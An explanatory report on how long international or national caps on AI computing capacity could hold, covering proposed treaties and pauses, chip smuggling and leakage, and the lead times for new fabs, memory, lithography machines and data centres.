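# How long caps on AI computing capacity can hold as new capacity is built

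## What is a cap on computing capacity, and when does it count as holding?

A cap on computing capacity is a limit that governments place on the computing power available for AI. It might restrict how much computing goes into a single AI model, how many specialised chips the world's factories make in a year, or who may own those chips. Supporters want to slow the development of AI systems they consider dangerous, or at least to keep the option of slowing it. How long a cap could do this depends on how quickly new capacity appears outside the limit and how much more developers learn to do with the capacity inside it.

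No international cap on AI computing or on the production of AI chips is in force as of December 2026. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. None of them limits compute, and the accord has no penalties. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, while US and Chinese officials prepared to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems. Neither effort involves a limit on chips or compute, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign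 SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The closest thing to a working limit is the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. They are one country's rules for particular buyers, and they don't limit total production. But they have been in force for four years, and the buyers they target have strong reasons to get around them. Most of the cases at the end of this section come from these controls.

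### Compute, chips and training

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though real training runs operate well below full speed.

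AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Each draws around 1,000 watts, and most of them sit in data centres. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

A developer first trains a model, adjusting it over weeks or months on large amounts of data, and then runs it to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Training needs far more hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), while a copy of the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. This is the main reason for aiming a cap at training. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists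 has to police very small clusters, and Barnett points out that nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted.

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. A chip is in one place at a time and its owner can keep others away from it, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large clusters are hard to hide, that officials can measure computing power, and that very few firms control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and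 Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

However, the count is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

### What a cap can limit

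The most common cap in current proposals is the training threshold, a limit on the total FLOP allowed in one training run. To enforce it, inspectors must be able to tell whether large clusters are doing training or inference, and to add up the operations in each training run. They also need some information about smaller clusters, since a developer might split one run across many sites that each go unnoticed.

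A government can instead limit the chips that one owner holds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) includes a severe example, a ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, which would let an owner keep five H100s. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a register of who owns each chip and a way to confirm where it is. They would also need to know who rents the chips, because a company can rent computing power that it could not lawfully buy.

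A production quota limits how many AI chips, or how much chip performance, factories may make in a period. Monitoring it means observing the output of the fabs (the factories that make chips on silicon wafers) and of the plants that package the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 fabs matter, so this may be the easiest cap to monitor. The unit of the quota also matters. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and if that continued, a quota counted in chips would let the permitted performance grow more than sixfold in four years. A quota counted in FLOP per second would prevent this, but the useful work chips can do could still grow faster than the quota. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out tasks, grew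 4.6 times in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6 times. FLOP per second also doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips, which both affect how much useful work a chip does.

Limits on chip type set a maximum performance for each chip, and inspectors must check designs and test finished products against that maximum. US export controls largely work this way.

A cap can also apply further upstream, to the factories and tools that make chips. Someone then has to track deliveries of chipmaking machines and watch for new factories. Scher and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this level deserves special attention because a country could join an agreement, build up a chip industry while inside it, and then withdraw with the ability to make chips for many years.

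Finally, a cap can restrict new data centres, which means watching building sites, power connections and cooling equipment. Satellites do this reliably for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operator is trying to hide them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to watching buildings when the parties are rival states, though they would do both.

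### Stock and flow

A cap can apply to the stock of chips, meaning all those in service, or to the flow, meaning the new chips added each year. A training threshold applies to the whole stock, while a production quota applies only to the flow.

If every chip lasts exactly five years and factories have added the same computing power each year, then once production stops, a fifth of the original stock retires each year and none is left after five years. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so most of the stock is young. The table shows both cases, with the stock when production stops set to 100.

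| Years after production stops | Stock, if past output was steady | Stock, if past output grew 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 98 |
| 2 | 60 | 95 |
| 3 | 40 | 85 |
| 4 | 20 | 61 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

After a period of fast growth, even a complete halt in chip production removes only about 15% of the computing power in the first three years. Under the same assumptions, if a quota froze output at its current level, the stock would keep growing for four years, to about three times its starting size, because each year's new chips would replace a much smaller batch made five years earlier.

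Working capacity can keep rising for a short time after chip sales stop completely, because buyers need time to install what they have bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. About 16 million of those would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. If sales had stopped then, working capacity could still have grown by about a quarter in the first case and two thirds in the second.

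How long chips last is disputed, and neither side has good failure data. AFP (2025) reported that before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed chips and servers would last about six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that chips last one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect, who blamed heat and electrical stress. Goedecke counters with Google's statement that eight-year-old chips it had designed were still in full use, and with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server built on the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

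Chips also leave the largest training runs for reasons other than wear. Epoch AI found that recent designs stayed in use for those runs for a median of 3.9 years after release, and then better ones replaced them. If production halted, owners would have no better chips to switch to and a strong reason to keep old ones running until they broke. The lifetimes seen in a growing industry therefore probably understate those under a strict cap.

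### Three tests of durability

A cap on computing capacity is holding when it meets three conditions: the producers and developers it binds obey the limit; leakage, the capacity that reaches users despite the cap, stays small relative to the permitted stock; and the limit still restrains what AI systems can do. A cap can meet one condition and fail another, and it is durable for as long as it meets all three.

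A company can obey a rule about where chips may go and still gain access to them by renting. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country's data centre has imported nothing, so it has not broken the rule. The US Commerce Department acted against this practice only on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the new rule, which requires a licence before covered chips go to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in some twenty other places, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* had already listed renting abroad as a way around checks that depend on tracing hardware.

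Chip smuggling into China shows that a limit can leak heavily and still have some effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls clearly failed the leakage test. Yet China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. The controls don't explain all of that gap, since Beijing reportedly told Chinese firms not to buy some of the Nvidia chips on offer, but they very likely explain some of it.

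The result of the leakage test also depends on the denominator. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of world sales, which a global cap might tolerate. Barnett objects to relying on shares because enough untracked chips could support a forbidden training run, however small their share. Together, 660,000 H100s would fill six clusters of 100,000.

A cap can fail to restrain AI development even when everyone complies with it. When the United States limited the performance of chips sold to China, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for export there. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) recounts that in January 2025, with the controls in force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, high-quality chatbot that startled the industry. The episode shows that developers can progress rapidly despite a limit on their chips. The controls may still have had an effect, because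 DeepSeek might have gone faster without them.

Training thresholds have the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways for a model to become more capable while its recorded training compute stays low. Its operator can let it compute for longer on each question. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or train an existing model a little further, typically using less than 1% of the original compute. General improvements in method also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year on the estimates Barnett cites. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but this makes leakage harder to detect. Each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rules, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

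## What caps have been proposed, and how long do their authors expect them to last?

Since 2025, researchers have proposed at least half a dozen ways to limit AI training or the chips it needs. They expect these limits to last anywhere from a short stopgap period to several decades, and few of their estimates are calculated. Some estimate how long governments would stay in an agreement, while others estimate how long a violator with hidden chips would need to build a dangerous system. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size too small for governments to police. If so, a cap lasts until better methods make dangerous training possible at that size, unless the parties abandon it earlier.

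### A ban on large training runs

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, published a draft treaty that limits AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

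Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A single small unmonitored cluster therefore couldn't break the ban quickly, although many linked clusters might.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, sit on its executive council, and try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for narrower agreements. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

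Chip production would continue under this agreement, and officials would track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. According to the commentary on a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, officials would normally approve chip sales within member countries. Approval would not be the default for chipmaking tools, because a member could build factories and then withdraw. Members would not sell chips or tools to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

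Total compute could therefore keep growing, and a country that left the agreement would keep the chips on its territory. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They write that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much more time to intervene.

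MIRI's researchers want the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. They doubt that five years would be enough to learn how to make very capable AI systems safe. They also say it is hard to predict whether the agreement would survive for decades. Either covert state projects or countries outside the coalition could end it.

The long duration of the MIRI agreement's cap on hardware use also depends heavily on a ban on research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues use the low estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, but even at that rate ordinary home computers would eventually matter without the ban. They think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, since two researchers can exchange an idea without leaving any physical trace.

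### Production quotas and a movable threshold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training above a chosen threshold. The controls include production quotas, export restrictions, a register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that enforces a FLOP limit. Governments already use similar quotas in other industries. OPEC members agree on how much oil each will pump, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly limits on how much of certain controlled drugs each manufacturer may make.

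Unlike a training threshold, a quota on chips would limit the total hardware available to a violator. It would act slowly, though, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years after a freeze in output.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two thresholds common in regulatory proposals: a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, which is ten times MIRI's, and a speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 H100s. They expect any fixed number to go out of date soon, so they propose a panel of experts with the power to revise it quickly, for instance when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute.

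They describe the pause as temporary, and they don't assume the political will or the technology for it exists yet. How long the pause lasted would depend on whether the panel could lower the threshold as fast as methods improved, and whether inspectors could still enforce the lower threshold.

### Chips that cannot train

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper published in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train new leading models and make inference-only chips instead. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, explained to Nautilus that training requires certain operations that running a finished model does not. Designers would restrict those operations on the new chips and could also make the chips run only approved models.

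In the most restrictive design, engineers build one approved model permanently into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon appears. Three of the working paper's authors point out in a Mint article that a pause would remove this drawback, because a chip tied to one model stays useful for longer if nobody is training new leading models. The pause would create demand for the hardware used to sustain it, which is unusual among these proposals.

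The three write in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday estimates about ten years, assuming both the United States and China take part. Fithian thinks that if either stayed out and openly expanded its AI industry, others could slow it down a lot, but that forcing a superpower to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. Fithian also thinks China is still far from making every part of the supply chain at home.

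The argument for ten years is that a violation would have to be large. According to Fithian, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. To go significantly beyond such a model, a violator would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Fithian adds that the chips leave long paper trails, because businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities.

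This argument weakens over time if methods keep improving. At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement per year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and about 1,200 after four. A decade-long pause would therefore require much slower progress. A shortage of training chips would slow progress, since researchers use them to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much.

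The existing chips are a second difficulty. The plan is to retire them once inference-only chips arrive in quantity. If owners kept them until they wore out, most of their computing power would remain after three years. Inspectors would have to monitor these chips in the meantime, and Fithian says the tools for doing so are still in development. Mint acknowledges that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips.

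Inference-only chips also do not stop operators from letting an approved model compute for longer on each question, and the factories would be making hardware very well suited to this.

### Plan A: more chips, under inspection

The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, would let computing capacity grow and inspect how its owners use it. Its *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026. The group recommends this course but does not predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development of leading models in 2035, when the models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, the group's scenario puts the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2030, so the plan gains ten years.

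Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, explains the controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers. They would find the chips already sold, through customer records and other means, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors could enter. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The rules would not cover ordinary computers. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that hundreds of consumer chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because delays and limited memory waste much of their computing power.

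The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. For the other 1.5%, it assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden them all and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. It calculates that the government would need somewhat more than a decade to build one. This is one of the few published time estimates based on a calculation, and it depends heavily on the share of chips found.

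That share seems optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, or roughly 5% of the total, to stay untraced. Governments might trace more of them, because they can use intelligence services and compel companies to open their records. But if the hidden share were 5%, a covert project would have more than three times the compute that the plan allows for. This would bring the danger forward by about one year if methods improved threefold a year, or by about three years if they improved 1.5-fold a year.

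Better chips and methods also limit how long a cap can last. A training run that now fills a huge data centre may eventually fit on a university's computers, and then anyone could hide it. Alexander thinks governments have a few decades before this happens. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), instead reports that the plan assumes untrackable compute will become feasible in ten years.

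Politics may well end the agreement first. Alexander compares it with arms control: the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's authors put the chance that their agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If that risk were the same every year, the agreement would have about an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change on which everything else depends. The plan's authors give the whole plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

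*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies a further problem with letting compute grow during a pause: the amount of hardware rises while permitted AI capability stays fixed. A government that decided to cheat in the fourth year would have far more compute than in the first, so it would reach and pass the permitted level sooner. The other side would have less time to respond, even though both had complied until then.

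The paper models how long each country would still choose to cooperate. In its main example, voluntary cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, which is still only about half of Plan A's five-year pause, and doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. These numbers depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so they are weak evidence that cooperation would end in any particular year. The mechanism is more convincing, and it applies equally to the MIRI agreement if its members keep adding chips.

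### Fewer chips

Plan A, announced in AI Futures Project's post *AI 2040*, would slow research on better methods but let companies build many data centres. A participant in the post's online discussion proposed a variant called "Plan A*", which would let research continue but restrict the supply of compute so heavily that research slowed down as well. The participant thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

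The participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* disagree mainly about how much research depends on compute. Another participant estimates that about 90% of progress in methods requires large-scale computing. If so, a shortage of chips would slow both hardware and methods, and a cap could plausibly last several decades. A third participant expects researchers to find a method efficient enough for modest hardware, in which case no limit on chips could last 15 years. This participant therefore wants legal limits on sharing research.

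A smaller legal supply also makes hidden chips more important. A secret project with 100,000 H100s would hold 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million. If governments had reduced the stock to one million, the same project would hold 10% and might be ahead of everyone who obeyed the rules. The agreement would also have to survive politically for much longer. At the yearly risk of collapse implied by Plan A's estimate, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 15 years and 14% of lasting 30.

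Some authors would stop the production of AI chips altogether. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It proposes this as a fallback if governments cannot monitor factories or prevent smuggling. A halt would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would give up everything useful that new chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to check that chip factories were not making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete halt as a feasible last resort. They judge that nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today because it would be too large and complex.

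*We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that a halt should be the first choice because hardware is the only physical point where governments can intervene.

A production halt would take years to shrink the existing stock of chips because most of them are new. MIRI's estimate that rebuilding would take a decade or more applies only if governments also dismantle the existing chips and the supply chain. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models already help developers build their successors, so a pause that begins later leaves a violator with less work to do. A halt in 2030 would therefore probably hold for less time than the same halt in 2026.

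Barnett describes two developments that could undo a halt by making new AI chip production much harder for governments to track. Many more companies and countries could start making the chips, or someone could invent a way to make them without enormous factories. Barnett calls the second possibility speculative.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill against new data centres. Under such a law, owners could still install newer chips in existing data centres, and developers could build abroad unless export rules prevented it. The bill is also a weaker measure than a national halt to AI development, which MIRI's researchers think would gain the United States only about six months.

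### Rules that only divide existing compute

Other proposals restrict how companies divide their chips between uses, without limiting the number of chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four options for the United States. The first is a temporary pause on improving leading models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. The group describes this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

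*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a less drastic version. Each company would record the computing time and purpose of every job on its chips. In the paper's example, a company's research on more capable AI falls from 66% of its compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen consider the basic records too easy to manipulate, but think further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

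A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute does not fix the amount, so the compute it allows grows as the company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the compute for this research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grew 2.6 times a year, as the world's recently did, this research would be back to its original amount of compute after about 15 months. The research would still be slower than without the rule, and regulators could reduce the percentage again.

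Such rules don't make chips scarce, which helps them last because producers outside the agreement have little extra reason to build factories. One government can also introduce them without waiting for others.

Foreign competition limits how long they can last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland was responding to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this rule, adopted in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by an estimated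 two or three days. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are far shorter than the decades that the international proposals aim for.

| Proposal | What it limits | Claimed duration | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research on better methods | Potentially decades | Governments can stop the research and find covert projects |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a movable threshold, with production quotas as one tool | Temporary | Regulators lower the threshold as methods improve |
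| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train leading models | A decade or more | The US and China both join, and training efficiency improves slowly |
| Plan A | Use of chips, through inspection, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Somewhat more than a decade before hidden chips become dangerous | Governments track 98.5% of chips |
| Plan A-star | Supply of compute | 15 to 30 years in many cases | Better methods depend on large amounts of compute |
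| Dismantling chips and their supply chain | Existing chips and new production | A decade or more for a violator to rebuild | Nobody can rebuild the industry in secret |
| 100% of compute for outside customers | How US companies use their chips | A stopgap | The government soon has better rules ready |

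## How long does it take to bring new computing capacity online?

The claimed durations of these proposals depend partly on how soon someone who stays outside or leaves a cap could make more AI chips. That takes from about two months to more than five years. A factory that already makes advanced chips can switch to AI chips within months. An experienced company usually needs three to five years to build a new factory, and a new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years.

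An AI chip contains at least one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. A separate plant joins them in a step called packaging, and the finished chip needs a data centre with a power supply. The scarcest of these inputs limits how much computing capacity can come online.

### Existing factories

TSMC names each generation of its technology after a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. It makes Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips on its 4-nanometre lines and many of the newest AI chips on its 3-nanometre lines. The two generations share 85% to 90% of their machines, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. TSMC can therefore move machines from one generation to the other without constructing a new building, and it is now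 doing so to make more 3-nanometre chips.

Switching production to another chip of the same generation is faster still. After the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Nvidia restarted production around January 2026 and had about 250,000 new chips by early March. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so these chips would be enough for two clusters equivalent to 100,000 H100s each. Nvidia already had a finished design and reserved capacity in TSMC's factories, so a switch probably can't happen much faster than this.

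AI companies can also outbid phone makers for the same production lines. IFP cites an estimate that AI will use about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would raise the output of AI chips by more than 40% even if the lines made no more wafers in total, but it would leave little more capacity to take from phone makers.

TSMC's factories have almost no slack now. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another US think tank, reports that the 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. A production quota would bring back slack, since factories would make fewer AI chips than they could. If a government with such factories then left the agreement, it could probably restore full production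 within months.

### Packaging and memory

TSMC also packages nearly every major AI chip. Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output, which is therefore below about 1.7 million. Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023. By May 2026 CNAS described the packaging shortage as less severe than the shortages of wafers and memory. Packaging capacity had expanded rapidly for three years, but in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was still tight enough to limit customers' growth.

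New packaging methods take about two years to move from a pilot line to production, judging by TSMC's plans for one it is testing now. Copying an existing line should take less time. Intel offers a rival method, which Wei welcomed as a way to relieve the pressure on TSMC. Packaging would therefore probably hinder an outside supplier less than making the wafers would.

SK Hynix and Micron have close to 80% of the high-bandwidth memory market, and Samsung has most of the rest. All three had sold their entire 2026 output in advance. Samsung planned to expand its capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, to around 250,000 wafers a month, but IFP calculates that this would add only about 10% to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron are building new factories that will not reach mass production before 2027.

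Memory makers can convert ordinary memory production lines to make high-bandwidth memory, but each gigabyte then takes three to four times as many wafers. The conversion leaves much less memory for phones and computers, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

The shortage also shows roughly how long changes in investment take to affect output. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and the industry ran short in 2026. A cap that only stopped new investment would probably also take about two or three years to slow the growth in chip production.

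### Lithography machines

Every new factory for leading AI chips needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML. The company sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that rate it would sell 68 a year, and makers of logic and memory chips compete for them. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss, the only supplier of the mirrors that focus the light in these machines.

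ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, a total of 69%. It still expects to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML began a large extension in Eindhoven in September 2026 and will finish the first phase in 2029. A new customer who ordered at the end of 2026 might therefore wait until about 2029 for a machine.

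Established customers are in a better position. TSMC arranges its purchases with the toolmakers well in advance and told analysts in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. ASML can also upgrade machines already in factories so that they process more wafers. A cap that covered only new chipmaking tools would not prevent these upgrades.

### A new fab, and the Arizona case

On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave the standard estimate that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. The second stage takes so long because engineers must install and adjust the machines, run test wafers and reduce the number of defective chips.

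An experienced company can sometimes build faster at a site it already uses. In October 2026 TSMC disclosed that it had decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, where it already has several. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the disclosure.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona took much longer. On 15 May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced plans for a plant that would process 20,000 wafers a month, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet posted on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. A shortage of workers then delayed the project. The plant started its first test wafers in April 2024, and Arizona Technology Council (2024) reported that month that volume production would follow in the first half of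 2025.

In the end, TSMC did slightly better than that. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said high-volume production started in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and three and a half after construction began. A case study of the project, *Epilogue* (2026), puts the start in early 2025, roughly a year behind schedule. By then TSMC had been making a newer generation of chips in Taiwan for about two years.

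The second Arizona fab has not been faster. In December 2022, TSMC announced that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). Workers put the last steel beam in place in February 2024 (GPEC, *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab*, 2024). The building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, more than three years after the frame went up. Some of that time may have been TSMC's choice, because it adjusts its schedules to demand. It recently moved this fab's opening date forward.

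A newcomer faces a harder task. Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to make its own chips, but Wei says there are no shortcuts for such rivals. TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing the project with Musk's side, on the condition that TSMC would operate any shared fab.

All these times assume the manufacturing process already exists. Wei said in July that developing a new generation of the process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

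### Data centres and power

Companies can build data centres faster than fabs. xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, powered partly by on-site gas turbines. Epoch AI allows a further three to six months for installing chips.

Power for many such sites takes far longer to arrange. A large cloud company told Wei that it had started work on its present power supply five or six years earlier, around 2020. This is one company's account of when it began planning, not a measure of how long a grid connection takes. It does suggest why power is not delaying every project now, since some of the largest buyers began arranging it years before they ordered the chips.

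CNAS concludes that chip manufacturing became the tightest limit on AI computing in 2026, replacing power, which had been the most common problem in 2024 and 2025. Much of the evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to exaggerate. Buyers, for example, want their suppliers to expand, and Wei has joked that customers' forecasts are each true but do not add up to the truth. H100s rent for more than they did several years ago, even though newer chips are available, so working computing capacity is scarce. But a shortage of power could also have raised those prices.

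The state of the factories is more convincing evidence that chip supply, rather than power, is the main limit. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for additional capacity, and it has already sold all the output of a fourth Arizona fab that was not yet under construction when CNAS published its report in May. If power were the main limit, unsold chips would be piling up. Nvidia did have about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, but these were older chips, and buyers may have thought them too expensive. The limit also differs between companies, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

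As long as chips are a tighter limit than data centres, a cap on chip production would slow the growth of computing capacity almost at once. A ban on new data centres would do less at first, because companies could keep installing chips at sites that already have power.

### Which steps set the total

Many of these steps can run at the same time. While builders work on a fab, its owner can order machines, memory makers can expand, and a cloud company can build the data centre and arrange its power. Chip designers can also use this time to prepare their products, which takes two to three years for a new manufacturing process.

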